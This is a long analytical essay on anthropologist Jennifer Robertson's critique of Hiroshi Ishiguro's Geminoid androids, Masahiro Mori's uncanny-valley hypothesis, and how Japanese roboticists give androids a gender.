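# Jennifer Robertson on Hiroshi Ishiguro's androids and the uncanny valley

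## Who Robertson, Ishiguro and Mori are and what each proposed

Jennifer Robertson is an anthropologist of Japan who has studied the country's humanoid robots since 2006, mainly to examine what their makers assume about people. Her examples include the androids of Hiroshi Ishiguro, an engineer at Osaka University who builds machines with silicone skin and the faces of real people, including himself. She has also written a critique of the "uncanny valley", the idea that people will find a robot eerie if it looks almost human. Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor in Tokyo, proposed the idea in 1970, when no such robots existed, and advised engineers to stop well short of copying a human. Ishiguro built copies anyway because he thought the attempt would teach him what a human being is.

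### Robertson's fieldwork and writings

Robertson taught anthropology and the history of art at the University of Michigan, where she is now professor emerita. In *Jennifer Robertson, 'Robo Sapiens Japanicus'*, a review of her book on robots, Mona Abaza traces Robertson's interest in the subject to a childhood in Tokyo, where Robertson became a fan of *Astro Boy* and *Gigantor*, two television cartoons with robot heroes. Robertson began the research in 2006 and did extensive fieldwork in 2007 and 2008. She interviewed roboticists, government bureaucrats, company officials, academics and consumers, and was a participant observer in robotics laboratories and at industrial exhibitions. Her earlier study *Takarazuka* (1998) is about an all-female theatre revue whose members play both men's and women's parts. She carried its question of how a performer makes a gender visible into her work on robots.

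Robertson published an article on humanoid robots and the Japanese family in 2007 and *Gendering Humanoid Robots* in the journal *Body & Society* in 2010. In 2014, Robertson compared Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with the ten laws for robots written by Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created Astro Boy. *An Oscar for Wakamaru* (2016) compared how roboticists give a machine a gender with how actors in Takarazuka and Kabuki theatre perform one. Robertson's book *Robo sapiens japanicus* (2018) brings together much of this work. The two of its seven chapters most relevant to androids are chapter 4, "Embodiment and Gender", which includes parts of the 2016 essay, and chapter 6, "Cyborg-Ableism beyond the Uncanny (Valley)". Robertson revised and expanded part of chapter 6 into *No Place for Robots* (2020), an essay on Mori.

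The book's general thesis is that humanoid robots reflect the values of whoever pays for them. They are expensive, so the laboratories that build them depend on money from the state and from companies. Abaza calls this the implicit argument of the whole work. Robertson had made it explicit in the 2016 essay, where she wrote that robotics "both mirrors and embodies state and corporate ideologies and priorities".

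Robertson has also presented her views to engineers. On 25 October 2012 she gave a paper at Osaka University's Graduate School of Engineering Science, where Ishiguro works, as a guest of its Cognitive Neuroscience Robotics Project. She translates the title as "Good Wife, Wise Mother-bot: Robot Gender, Retroism in Robotics". The title plays on "good wife, wise mother", an old Japanese slogan for women's education.

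### Humanoids, androids, gynoids and Geminoids

In *No Place for Robots*, Robertson describes a robot as an aggregate of technologies, such as sensors, software, motors and batteries, that can interact with its environment under some human programming and supervision. Her definition does not mention appearance, and most robots look nothing like people. Her 2018 definition, which Abaza quotes, allowed for robots that act autonomously. By 2020 she had removed that and added that no truly autonomous robots were in service.

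A humanoid is a robot of plastic and metal whose body resembles a human one to some extent. An android also has skin-like silicone, and its makers intend it to look like a real person. Robertson calls an android that looks like a woman a "gynoid", while Ishiguro uses "android" for either gender in his papers. Ishiguro coined "geminoid" for a remote-controlled android that duplicates a particular living person.

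### Android science

Ishiguro's case for building androids starts from a problem in how researchers study people's responses to robots. They had mostly compared one robot behaviour with another and left the robot's appearance to industrial designers. In *Building artificial humans to understand humans* (2007), Ishiguro and Nishio call this neglected issue the "appearance versus behavior" problem. For example, if volunteers warm to a robot that nods while they talk, but it has a metal head and camera lenses for eyes, the experimenter cannot tell whether they are responding to the nod, the head or the combination. As evidence that the problem arises in practice, Ishiguro and Nishio cite brain-imaging studies in which certain areas stayed inactive when people watched a non-human agent perform an action.

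They expect a machine that looks and moves like a person to let researchers separate the two influences. Engineers need findings from psychology and neuroscience to make an android convincing, and cognitive scientists can use androids to test hypotheses about human beings. Ishiguro named this exchange android science. Its stated goal is to build a humanlike robot and, in doing so, find the essential factors that make something seem human.

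Two further ideas from Ishiguro and Nishio shape the programme. They hold that a person may know that the figure opposite is an android and still react to it as a human, so conscious and unconscious recognition can differ. They also argue that one can define a human in two ways, by organic mechanism or by appearance, because nobody in an ordinary conversation can see the mechanism inside the other party. They published the paper in a journal on artificial organs, and they note that progress in that field is already confusing the distinction.

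To build an android, Ishiguro's team takes moulds of a real person's body with dental impression material and casts them in plaster. Because soft human skin loses its shape under the mould, professional artists then restore the detail on a clay model, from which the team makes a silicone skin five millimetres thick. Actuators, which produce movement, sit under the skin. Ishiguro chose ones driven by compressed air because they are almost silent and give way naturally when someone pushes the android. They need a large external compressor, so the androids could not walk.

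Conversation was a harder problem than movement. People who met an android expected it to talk like a human, but the AI of the mid-2000s could not sustain a long exchange. In *Geminoid* (2007), Nishio, Ishiguro and Hagita describe an android that a human operator speaks through. They formed its name from the Latin *geminus*, "twin", and a suffix indicating similarity. Researchers had used earlier androids to study human nature in general. Because a Geminoid is the double of one individual, it would let them study the narrower subjects of personality and *sonzaikan*, or presence, the sense that someone is there.

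### The machines and the people they resemble

Ishiguro's technical papers explain how the team copied a person but do not always name the person. Several of the names come from interviews and press reports.

- Repliee R1, early 2000s. This was the first prototype, a child. In an interview with Scientific American, Ishiguro confirmed that it was a replica of his daughter, then four years old. Her copy was too small to hold the actuators that natural movement required, and he turned to adults.
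- Repliee Q1 and Q1expo, 2005. Ishiguro built this adult woman with Kokoro, a Tokyo robotics company that also makes the related Actroid androids. Scientific American's *Android Science* identifies the model as Ayako Fujii, a newscaster at the broadcaster NHK.
- Repliee Q2, in use by 2007. It is another adult woman from Osaka University and Kokoro, with 42 actuators in the upper body, 13 of them in the head. Ishiguro and Nishio describe casting from "a real human" without giving a name.
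- Geminoid HI-1, July 2006. The model is Ishiguro. The team worked from a cast of his body, MRI scans and photographs, and fitted 50 actuators: 13 in the face, 15 in the torso and 22 in the arms and legs. It always remains seated.
- Geminoid-F, April 2010. The "F" stands for "female". According to National Geographic's *Robot Geminoid F*, the model is a Japanese woman whose identity remains undisclosed. ISPR's *Geminoid F* (2010) reports that it needs only 12 actuators and a small compressor that runs on household current. ISPR gives HI-1 46 actuators for comparison, four fewer than its makers count.
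- Geminoid-DK, 2011. Engadget's *Geminoid F* names the model as Henrik Scharfe, a professor at Aalborg University in Denmark.

Ishiguro has continued to make android copies of himself since HI-1, and his laboratory at Osaka University now lists models up to Geminoid HI-6. When Nautilus asked why he had started from the idea that a robot should copy somebody, Ishiguro said that the first was a copy of his daughter. He then thought it better to copy himself because he could easily compare the android with its original. He added that the android now speaks through a large language model and talks very much like him.

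Other androids have been modelled on more famous people. In *Review—How Human is Human?*, Poulton lists the traditional storyteller Katsura Beichō, the television personality Matsuko Deluxe and the novelist Natsume Sōseki. Poulton calls all of these androids Geminoids, along with those of the daughter and the newscaster. That stretches the term, since Sōseki died in 1916 and the two Repliee androids predate it. ERICA, another android in the laboratory, is not modelled on a real person. Osaka University states that its appearance was designed with computer graphics to have the features found in the faces of beautiful people.

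### Mori's valley

Mori, born in 1927, studied electrical engineering at Nagoya University and received his doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 1959. His early research included work on artificial fingers. In 1970 an editor at *Energy*, a magazine of the Japanese subsidiary of the oil company Esso, asked him to write something for an issue on robotics and thought. When Kageki (2012) asked him in *An Uncanny Mind* where the idea for the essay had come from, Mori called the uncanny valley "my intuition" and said that wax figures had seemed creepy to him since childhood, and that the electronic prosthetic hands then under development gave him the same sensation.

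The essay is three pages long. Its Japanese title, *Bukimi no tani*, usually appears in English as "the uncanny valley", a translation Robertson disputes. Mori's *The Uncanny Valley* (2012), the English version he authorised, opens with monotonically increasing functions, y = f(x), in which y increases whenever x does. For example, a car moves faster the further the driver presses the accelerator. Mori thinks people tend to imagine that everything behaves this way, but a hiker's altitude doesn't always increase on the way to the summit, because the path drops into valleys.

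Mori hypothesised that our feeling towards robots rises, falls and rises again as they become more like humans. The horizontal axis of his graph is the degree of likeness to a human being, from 0 to 100 percent. The vertical axis is *shinwakan*, which the translators render as "affinity" and Robertson as "familiar feeling", and it can take negative values. An industrial robot, a jointed arm without a face, lies near the origin because people feel hardly any affinity for it. A toy robot with a face, two arms and two legs sits halfway up the first hill. Past the top of that hill, affinity drops suddenly as likeness increases, and the curve falls below zero. It then climbs again, passing *bunraku* puppets, to a second, higher peak, where Mori puts the healthy human being.

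Mori's main example of something in the valley is a prosthetic hand. The best ones of the time had wrinkles, veins, fingernails and even fingerprints, and could pass for real at a glance. But when someone shakes the hand and feels its limp, boneless grip and cold surface, Mori writes, "we lose our sense of affinity, and the hand becomes uncanny". The *bunraku* puppet evokes more affinity, even though it is less realistic close up, because the audience sits at some distance and becomes absorbed in the performance, and the movements of the puppet's hands and eyes look close to human ones.

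Movement makes the curve steeper, raising the peaks and deepening the valley. A switched-off industrial robot is just a greasy machine, but people feel some affinity for it once its gripper moves like a hand. A prosthetic hand, already near the bottom of the valley, becomes eerier when its fingers start to close. Mori cited a robot at that year's world's fair in Osaka that had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face so that it could smile. Its designer had explained that speed was crucial, and that at half speed the smile turned from happy to creepy.

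Mori explains this only briefly. When a healthy person dies, they drop from the second peak to the bottom of the valley, becoming a cold, pale corpse. He suspects that the eerie sensation is part of an instinct for self-preservation that guards against nearby dangers, such as corpses and members of other species, though he concedes that he had not yet thought deeply about the question.

Mori is firmer in his practical advice that designers should aim for the first peak, where likeness is moderate and affinity considerable, and not risk trying to reach the second. He gives eyeglasses as an example. They look nothing like eyeballs, yet a good pair can be charming, and a stylish artificial hand might likewise succeed where a realistic one looks pitiful. Mori ends by asking for an accurate map of the valley, partly so that robotics can help us understand what makes us human. Ishiguro's programme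 shares that aim, but it requires the very humanlike robots that Mori advised designers not to build.

According to Mori, his essay drew no response in 1970 and received attention outside Japan only after a robotics conference in 2005. When Kageki asked whether designers should still aim for the first peak, Mori said he always tells them to stop there. He didn't think a robot that looks exactly like a human being would even be interesting to make.

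## What the Geminoid assumes about being human and being present

Ishiguro's case for copying a person despite Mori's advice combines three claims. He holds that a person can be present somewhere through a copy, that the copy has to look like that person, and that building copies shows what a human being is. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. Judging them requires knowing how much of the Geminoid's performance comes from the machine and how much from its operator.

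### How Geminoid HI-1 works

The system consists of the android, the operator's console and the Geminoid server, a computer that links the two over the internet. As Nishio and colleagues describe it, the operator watches the android and its surroundings on two monitors, hears visitors through a headphone and answers into a microphone, and the android plays the operator's voice. An infrared motion-capture system tracks the corners of the operator's lips, and software turns their positions into commands for the android's mouth.

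Copying the operator's lip movements directly did not work, because a human face uses many more muscles for speech than the android has actuators, and compressed air is slow to respond. The team studied how Ishiguro's lips moved and wrote rules of thumb to convert the operator's movements into ones the android could manage. The server also delays the sound so that the actuators have time to start and the speech matches the mouth.

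Nobody could steer all 50 actuators by hand in real time, so the operator clicks a mouse to trigger ready-made movements, such as a nod or a stare in a certain direction. The server automatically makes the android blink and appear to breathe. These small movements differ according to whether the android is "speaking" or "listening", and the server blends them with the operator's commands. A reviewer of *How Human Is Human?* in the Asian Review of Books finds details such as the simulated breathing "strikingly pointless". The makers include them because they think that the more human a robot looks, the more sophisticated its behaviour must be to seem natural.

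Robertson gives a much shorter account in *No Place for Robots*. She calls Geminoids "telepresencing devices" that sit and are capable only of facial expressions. Their eyebrows and mouths move in time with those of a backstage operator wearing sensors, "somewhat like a ventriloquist speaking through an electronically activated mannequin". She is right that HI-1's words came from its operator, but she understates what the body can do, since 37 of the 50 actuators are in the torso, arms and legs. She also leaves out the server, which makes HI-1 blink without the operator deciding when, whereas a ventriloquist has to work every part of the dummy.

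### Whether a person can be present through a copy

Ishiguro's group studies both *sonzaikan*, or human presence in general, and "personal presence", the sense of being with a certain individual. A passer-by senses human presence in a stranger on a bench, but senses personal presence only in a friend or relative.

The evidence for the first kind comes mostly from demonstrations of HI-1. Ishiguro reported that he and his visitors got used to talking through the android in less than five minutes. Most visitors said they took it for a person at first and felt nervous when they realised it was a robot, but that the feeling faded as they talked. When someone poked the android's face while Ishiguro was operating it, he felt poked, although the system sent him no signal of touch. Gygi reports in *Robot Companions*, drawing on a book Ishiguro published in 2009, that other operators reacted to a poke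 in the same way and that their posture came to match the android's.

These are the makers' own observations, with no comparison group. Nishio and colleagues wondered whether visitors had treated HI-1 as just a communication device, like a telephone or a videophone. That is close to Robertson's view, and it need not count against the claim, since people on the telephone also feel that they are with someone. Ishiguro used the android to attend laboratory meetings, and ATR, the institute that developed HI-1, planned research on sending it to meetings in a person's place. Calling it a telepresence device makes clear that the presence people feel is the operator's.

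### Whether the copy has to look like the person

The group's own test of personal presence was discouraging. In *Representing Personal Presence with a Teleoperated Android*, Nishio, Ishiguro and colleagues (2007) had two children talk and do simple tasks with Ishiguro in some sessions and with HI-1, an android he operated, in others. In person, he kept his movements small to match the android's. One child was his ten-year-old daughter, who had been the model for Repliee R1. The other was a researcher's four-year-old son, who did not know Ishiguro. Nobody told the children whom the android copied or who was operating it.

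In his first task with the android, the boy spoke about 1 percent as much as it did, while in the same task with Ishiguro he spoke more than Ishiguro. By his second session with the android, the difference had almost vanished. He had become used to the android but had not recognised Ishiguro in it. He said it was somebody he had never met, though he easily recognised Ishiguro from one day to the next. After first meeting Ishiguro, the boy had insisted that Ishiguro was a robot, and he changed his mind only after meeting the android.

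The daughter worked out that her father was controlling the robot from somewhere else. The researchers think she could tell from his voice and what he said. She still found the android scary because its features and movements were strange, and she preferred her real father, partly because the robot couldn't play video games with her. Nishio and colleagues concluded that a close likeness and the person's own words were not enough, and that HI-1 was on the whole worse than existing communication systems at conveying individuality. A case study of two children, without statistical tests, can't settle whether they were right, but they had every reason to hope for a better result.

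Ishiguro's later designs dropped the likeness to a particular person. Osaka University's *Telenoid* describes a remotely operated android in soft vinyl with so few features that it could be anyone. Users hug it while they talk, and the laboratory says they feel as if they are facing the operator. Ishiguro's *From Teleoperated Androids to Cellphones as Surrogates* adds that people adapt to it easily, and describes a version the size of a mobile phone called Elfoid.

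If people feel the operator's presence through a Telenoid, presence does not require a copy of the operator's face, even if an exact copy is useful for comparison with the original. Robertson's comparison to a ventriloquist's dummy fits the Telenoid better than HI-1, because a dummy doesn't have to look like the ventriloquist either. She had expected likeness to matter more, predicting in a 2010 interview with Tomoko Tamari that people would probably have personal "robo-proxies" with their own features.

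### What building a copy can show about people

In the same interview, Robertson said that roboticists "almost uniformly" claim to build robots because they are interested in what a human being is. She found this counterintuitive, citing CB2, a child robot whose makers had built it from data on child development and were using it to study child development. Her implied objection is that researchers can learn from a robot only what its builders put into it. She also suggested that humanoids have a practical use, since they help researchers avoid some of the ethical and legal limits on experimenting on people.

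She also found it intriguing that some people are "(dare I say, narcissistically) obsessed with creating synthetic life". Her example was Craig Venter's laboratory-made bacterium, but the description could easily apply to Ishiguro, who keeps building copies of himself. The Robot Report describes a talk in Denmark at which he showed his fourth copy, which portrays him at 41, and said he had been improving himself just as he had been improving the robot.

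Still, Ishiguro learned something from HI-1 that he had not put into it. He reported that seeing it sit still was like looking in a mirror, but that once it moved he could not recognise himself, even though people who knew him well said the movements were his. He concluded that we do not perceive our own unconscious movements objectively. This is a modest finding, and he might have learned the same thing from a video recording.

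In *Robot double*, Yuji Sone (2013) gives this use of the androids more weight than Robertson does. Sone, who writes from theatre and performance studies, treats them as "reflexive tools" with which Ishiguro investigates human identity. He calls the attitude behind them "reflexive anthropomorphism", an idea of how the self relates to others that he ties equally to Buddhism and Japanese mythology. On this reading, Ishiguro copies himself to see himself from outside. That makes "narcissistic" a less convincing description of the work, though it doesn't rule out vanity as a motive.

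Ishiguro defended his approach in an interview for Nautilus' *How Human Is Human?* (2026). He rejects the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a text conversation. People also communicate by gesture and eye contact, he says, and nobody has a definition of a human being to test a machine against. Instead, he builds a robot, sees whether people feel a humanlike presence, and improves the robot.

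This approach avoids building to a fixed definition, but it measures people's reactions. Whether it also shows what a human *is* depends on a view from Ishiguro's 2009 book. Gygi reports that Ishiguro wrote there that humans have no mind and simply believe that others have one. If having a mind just means that others believe you have one, then studying presence is studying humanness. Anyone who thinks that people have minds whether or not others notice will conclude that the androids show only which cues we respond to.

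Somebody also has to choose the cues, and Robertson's general thesis, that robots reflect the values of the people behind them, is most persuasive here. Ishiguro told Nautilus that his team had argued about whether its android of the novelist Natsume Sōseki, who was violent at home, should be violent too. Ishiguro's policy was to leave out the bad sides of famous people after their death, as statues do. He added that nobody yet has the technology to mimic a real person's many personalities. So for now the android presents Sōseki as its makers would like people to remember him.

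### The dispute over Shinto

Robertson has another explanation, for robots in Japan generally, of why a machine might seem to be someone. In a passage from her 2010 article that Gygi quotes, she attributes the Japanese view of robots as benign living beings first of all to Shinto, which she describes as native animistic beliefs. She writes that *kami*, or vital forces, are present in trees, rocks and animals and also in dolls, cars and robots. *Inochi*, the Japanese word for life, can also refer to the essential quality of a made object. Robots are therefore "living things within the Shinto universe". If so, a robot would not need a human face or a human operator to seem alive to a Japanese visitor.

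The historian Yulia Frumer, who otherwise praises Robertson's scholarship, rejects this explanation. She found no such animism in the writings of Japanese roboticists, although they often referred to Buddhist metaphysics. In 2017 she interviewed Mori by telephone and Ishiguro in Osaka. She reports that the roboticists she spoke to dismissed the Shinto connection as populist nonsense, and that Ishiguro shuddered at the word "culture".

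Gygi objects on historical grounds. Scholars know very little about early Shinto, and he traces Robertson's picture of it as an egalitarian religion of nature to a group of Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s. He also points out that many factories held ceremonies to consecrate their robots in the early 1980s, but stopped as robots became common. A settled belief that robots are alive should have lasted after the robots were no longer new. Gygi thinks objects come to seem alive through particular techniques and encounters, such as when a robot dog ignores a command and its owner attributes this to its personality.

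Ishiguro's recent statements are closer to Robertson's account than what he told Frumer. He told Nautilus that Europeans consider humans special, whereas the Japanese can feel humanity in natural things, for example at a shrine, and so "never hesitate to accept a new technology". According to *Future of Life*, his pavilion at Expo 2025 in Osaka began with a history of objects that the Japanese have imbued with life. In a thesis on robots and AI in Japan, Gray (2026) found that interlocutors also often invoked Shinto reverence for the spirits in things, along with Buddhist teachings.

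Frumer's interviews therefore don't show what Japanese roboticists say in general, or even what Ishiguro always says. But his remarks to a foreign magazine show how he presents his androids abroad. Those remarks are weak evidence of why visitors respond to the androids, and HI-1's visitors said that conversation made their unease disappear. Robertson gave religion a smaller role when Daniel White interviewed her about her 2018 book. She said that individual roboticists' spiritual orientations do not seem to affect how they collaborate in the laboratory.

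### What the androids do without an operator

In 2020, Robertson denied that any truly autonomous robots were in service. She explained that robots either followed programmed software, with the help of floor sensors, or were activated by someone using a remote control. She had already warned White that most consumer robots were one-off prototypes and that their makers heavily edited and sped up the impressive videos. She cited Jibo, a home robot that raised nearly $4 million from the public. *Time* listed it among the best inventions of 2017, but its maker soon closed.

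Her warning applied to the Geminoid of those years. *Would you copy your mind to a robotic body-double?* (Dvorsky, 2013) describes Ishiguro's appearance with his double at New York's Lincoln Center. At the end, the android, which a person offstage was controlling, said it would soon give better presentations than he did.

Other androids from Ishiguro's group needed less help. As early as 2007, Repliee Q2 ran a program that used cameras, microphones and floor sensors to respond to people nearby. *Does the Appearance of Autonomous Conversational Robots Affect User Spoken Behaviors* (2025), a study of robots at a conference, cites "Talking with ERICA, an autonomous android", a paper on the group's android with a computer-designed face. Whether Robertson's sentence is accurate therefore depends heavily on how one reads "truly" and "in service".

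A large language model now generates the Geminoid's conversation. According to Nautilus, Ishiguro has given his latest copy the contents of his books and interviews, and he uses it to lecture at conferences and teach his classes. He says that students like talking to it because it can answer any question, and that it is now cleverer than he is.

Kageyama (2026), in *This professor asked his robot clone about the future*, reports that the android appeared at a robotics summit in Tokyo in May. It said, in a slightly monotonous voice, that robots would coexist with people and were "the mirror of human beings". Kageyama does not report whether software or an operator supplied the answer. Either way, the thought was Ishiguro's, since he had used almost the same phrase as the title of a talk in 2009.

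The public can now meet more of these machines, though mostly at the kind of temporary exhibition where Robertson said people encountered androids. The Expo pavilion had about thirty avatars and robots. Two of them, from the Guardian Robot Project, introduced visitors to the pavilion and could adapt their conversation to the situation (*GRP collaborates with the Signature Pavilion "Future of Life" at Expo 2025*, 2025). Happyell's *After the Expo* reports that a follow-up exhibition in Tokyo offered conversations with an android of Sōseki.

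The ventriloquist comparison still suits a Geminoid with an operator. It fails when the language model is running, because no person is choosing the words, although the face and most of the opinions are still Ishiguro's. "Telepresence" no longer fits either, because HI-1 let visitors talk to a man in another room, while a student who questions the new Geminoid may get an answer that Ishiguro never hears.

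## How the female androids are given a gender

Ishiguro used Geminoid HI-1 to attend meetings in his place, while the makers of the female androids intended them for work such as greeting customers and sitting with hospital patients. Robertson thinks roboticists copy the human division of labour onto machines because most of them have never questioned it. She calls this "robo-sexism" in the title of her 2010 article, and Tamari quotes the article's claim that "Humanoid robots are the vanguard of posthuman sexism", meaning sexism carried over from people to machines.

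### Robertson's argument

In her 2016 essay, Robertson begins with people, using "sex" for biological differences between their bodies and "gender" for the conventions of dress, posture, gesture and speech that they learn and perform. A person can perform a gender that doesn't match their sex, as on the Japanese stage, where men play women's roles in Kabuki and women play men's roles in Takarazuka. Geisha once tried to emulate the Kabuki actors who played women.

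We seldom see anyone's genitals in everyday life, so we judge gender by these conventions. In 1978 Suzanne Kessler and Wendy McKenna called such visible markers "cultural genitals", and Robertson applies the term to robots. A robot has no biological sex, so only its hair, clothes, voice and posture make it seem male or female.

Some gender theorists would reject the distinction Robertson starts from. Perugia and Lisy (2023), in *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, take up the philosopher Judith Butler's argument that sex is as socially constructed as gender. If Butler is right, people are more like robots than Robertson's contrast implies, since their sex also depends on how others classify them. Robertson goes some way towards this view herself when she notes that ideas about gender influence how people decide whether a baby's genitals look properly male or female.

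People recognise the gender markers only if they know how to read them. Wakamaru, a yellow household robot from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, takes its name from a twelfth-century warrior, and its conical body combines samurai armour with the pleated *hakama* worn over a man's kimono. When Robertson shows the robot to her Michigan students, almost all of them see a "fembot" because the shape looks like a petticoat. The company's English website used to call Wakamaru "he", but since 2010 the company has described it as neither male nor female. Robertson noticed the robot's name in a different typeface where the pronouns would have been.

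Robertson told White that the role a roboticist imagines for a humanoid determines its gender at the design stage. In her essay's two examples, Guard Robot D1, a security robot, is bulky and dark blue like a police officer, while Posy, intended as a receptionist, is slender and white and wears a gossamer dress. Most roboticists are men who have never taken a class in gender studies, and she blames such choices on their assumption that men earn the money and women keep the house. According to the essay, women make up 13.8 percent of Japan's science and engineering professionals, the lowest share in the developed world. She thinks hiring more women would not be enough, because a female roboticist may accept the same conventions.

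Robertson also points out that the laboratories depend on state and corporate money. She told White that the funders' priorities are conservative and tend to reinforce the status quo. Two chapters of her book examine the ideas about the family in Innovation 25, a 2007 Japanese government proposal for a society full of robots. She concludes that humanoids strengthen the roles they copy. In the abstract of her lecture *Gendering Robots*, she writes that advanced technology "can be deployed to reinforce conservative models of sex/gender roles", along with ethnic nationalism and "traditional" families.

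Robertson could be right about what makes a robot look male or female even if she is wrong about why designers make the choices they do and how the robots affect society.

### Repliee's face and the Actroids' jobs

According to Tamari, the 2010 article describes a female robot by Ishiguro whose face draws on that of the average young Japanese woman. Robertson reads this face as "a topographical map of and for a national ethnic identity". Presumably she means that it both records what its makers think a Japanese woman looks like and sets a standard. Robertson told Tamari that people in Japan promote humanoids as a way to reduce the need for immigration, and that this supports a myth of ethnic homogeneity. An average face suits this myth because it lets one face represent the whole nation.

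The reading does not fit every android in the series. Repliee Q1expo has the face of a particular newscaster, and Ishiguro and Nishio describe casting Repliee Q2 from a real person. Robertson told Tamari that roboticists prefer generic "Japanese" faces and named HI-1 as the only exception, overlooking the androids modeled on the newscaster and Ishiguro's daughter. Viewers may well find a national television newscaster's face representative, but that is a different argument from one about averaging.

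When Tamari asked about robots with Ainu or Okinawan faces, Robertson replied that the vast majority of Japanese nationals do not differ visibly by ethnic group. She pointed out that Sanrio had distinguished its "ethnic" Hello Kitty figures by clothing alone. On that account, a silicone face can only make a robot look Japanese as opposed to foreign, and cannot show that it is not Ainu. Her reading of the face therefore works better as a point about immigration than about Japan's own minorities.

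The evidence about jobs is stronger. Abaza reports from the book that the makers of the Actroids, the commercial relatives of Repliee, designed them for "typical" women's jobs, such as greeting customers in upmarket shops, bars, office complexes and museums. Kokoro (2010), the company that makes them, advertised its new Actroid-F by its "cute looks" and hoped to place it in medicine. The two men whom Ishiguro's group had copied as Geminoids by 2011 were both professors. This contrast is what we would expect if Robertson is right, although a professor who copies himself isn't really choosing the robot's gender to suit a job.

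The pattern is older than Japanese robotics. In *R.U.R.* (1920), the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", the director of a robot factory says that customers want female models as waitresses, shop-girls and secretaries. Robertson cites the scene as a forerunner of Japanese practice, but it also suggests that customer demand may be another explanation for that practice. Commercial products can follow the same convention without looking like androids. In *Social Robots as the Bride*, Liu analyses Azuma Hikari, a Japanese hologram character, and finds a stereotyped "ideal bride" who is good at housework and subordinate to a "Master"-like husband.

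### Momoko and Takeo on stage

In 2008 the playwright Oriza Hirata, who collaborates with Ishiguro, cast two Wakamaru robots in *I, Worker*. The play lasts 20 minutes, as long as the robots' batteries do. The robots, Momoko and Takeo, are live-in servants to a childless and unhappy married couple. The husband is reluctant to work, and Takeo begins to behave the same way, while remarking that people created robots to work.

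Robertson describes how the production presents Momoko as female and Takeo as male, though they are the same model. Momoko wears an apron and Takeo a bow tie. Both have monotonous synthetic voices, but Momoko's is higher and slower. Momoko's arms stay close to the body, move in curves and often cross in front, which makes the robot look smaller. Takeo moves more geometrically and stands with arms at the sides, in a more open posture. Momoko also gazes into the distance for long periods and seems to smile more, an effect the production enhances with head angle and lighting. Both robots hang their heads to apologise and tilt them to show doubt.

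Actors in Takarazuka and Kabuki use the same techniques, and Hirata had worked with the Takarazuka company. The scene is good evidence for Robertson's claim about cultural genitals, because the robots' bodies are identical and only the markers differ. It is weaker evidence for her claim that a robot's intended job determines its gender, since Momoko and Takeo have the same job. The scene also reflects the choices of a theatre production, because the audience has to be able to tell the two yellow, cone-shaped robots apart.

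*Sayonara* (2010) fits Robertson's account of gendered work better. In this short play by Hirata, Geminoid-F is a caregiver who reads poetry in Japanese, German and French to a terminally ill young woman. A longer film version, which opened in Tokyo in 2015, follows the android's gradual breakdown after an explosion at a nuclear power plant has made Japan uninhabitable.

Robertson does not think that putting robots on stage makes their gender roles more progressive. She argues that human and robot actors both show that gender is artificial and then restore the division between male and female, because each performance depends on the audience recognising a man or a woman. She makes the same argument about an android whose gender changed offstage.

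### Kurokawa-kun

According to Robertson, Geminoid-F was training as an intake nurse, who would take patients' medical histories and tell them what to expect in hospital. In 2011, members of the public asked why the makers were training only female robots as nurses. In response, the makers changed the android's hair and clothes and lowered its voice to create "Kurokawa-kun" (*kun* is a suffix for boys' and men's names). Robertson calls the result a robot *otokoyaku*, the Takarazuka term for a woman who plays men.

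She cites a video whose title names Actroid-F. Actroid-F is closely related to Geminoid-F, which Osaka University and ATR developed. Kokoro describes Actroid-F as its commercial model, with equivalent basic specifications and a slightly different exterior. The male version, however, came from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), according to Payne's *Actroid-F android gets a brother, and sight* (2012), which links to the same video. Science Space Robots' *Japanese Scientists Build a Brother for Female Actroid-F Android Robot* (2011) names Kokoro as AIST's partner.

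Ishiguro was a co-investigator on the wider project under Yoshio Matsumoto of AIST, according to *Adaptive Control for Symbiotic Android Robot*, KAKEN's record of the state research grant. Robertson's mistake about the machine and its makers is therefore small, but it matters if the case is used as evidence about Ishiguro's own laboratory.

The video also shows two androids, so Kurokawa was a counterpart to the female Actroid-F, not a replacement. In Science Space Robots' transcript, the female android asks the male one its age (26) and whether it would like to take a photo together. Gizmodo's *Japanese androids herald our glorious androgynous future* quotes the developers as saying that the two were mechanically the same and had the same face under their wigs. *Potentiality of Android to Support Elderly People* (Yoshikawa, Wakita and Matsumoto, 2011) states that the team modelled Actroid-F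 on a real woman. Robertson's comparison with an *otokoyaku* is apt because Kurokawa is a copy of a woman's face in a man's wig and make-up.

Yoshikawa and colleagues also help to show what the female android was for. They dressed it in a nurse's uniform because they expected to use it in hospitals and homes for the elderly. If a man was operating it, software could convert his voice into a woman's. They proposed four uses:

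- sitting beside a doctor and responding to the patient with nods and smiles
- keeping elderly people company
- letting a clinician or a distant relative talk through it
- presenting psychological tests in exactly the same way each time

The grant's stated aim was to make androids "good listeners". A smiling listener in a nurse's uniform is close to the kind of role Robertson had in mind, although her intake nurse is not on the list.

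The developers gave their interviewer a different reason for the male version than the one Robertson reports. They said the pair would be useful for "comparing the impressions made by male and female robots". They may have had both reasons.

Whitacre, summarising a talk Robertson gave at MIT, writes that Japanese roboticists assign gender on the basis of "rigid assumptions". If the public's question did prompt Kurokawa, these roboticists were not very rigid, since they used little more than a wig and cosmetics to produce a male version the year after Kokoro launched Actroid-F. But they had started with a woman in a nurse's uniform, and by Robertson's account it was outsiders who asked why.

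Robertson would reply that the change left the division between male and female intact. She compares the rules of Takarazuka with two of Osamu Tezuka's fictional laws for robots. The sixth law forbids male and female robots from ever changing roles, and the seventh forbids a robot from changing its appearance or identity without permission. Kurokawa's makers decided on the change, as a theatre director assigns a part. But a male android nurse would break the sixth law if nursing is a woman's role.

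Her reply also makes the thesis hard to test. If both a female nurse and a recognisably male one reinforce the convention, almost any humanoid will count as confirmation. Ishiguro has built a robot that people cannot easily classify as male or female, which would be a better test.

### What funding and society explain

The state also funded the Telenoid, the soft android with so few features that it could be anyone. That work ran from October 2010 to March 2015, and Ishiguro's final report describes a search for the minimum human features needed to convey a person's presence. The Actroid-F research ran from July 2009 to March 2014 on a grant of ¥92.82 million. KAKEN's summary of that project mentions expressive faces and tests in schools and hospitals, but not gender.

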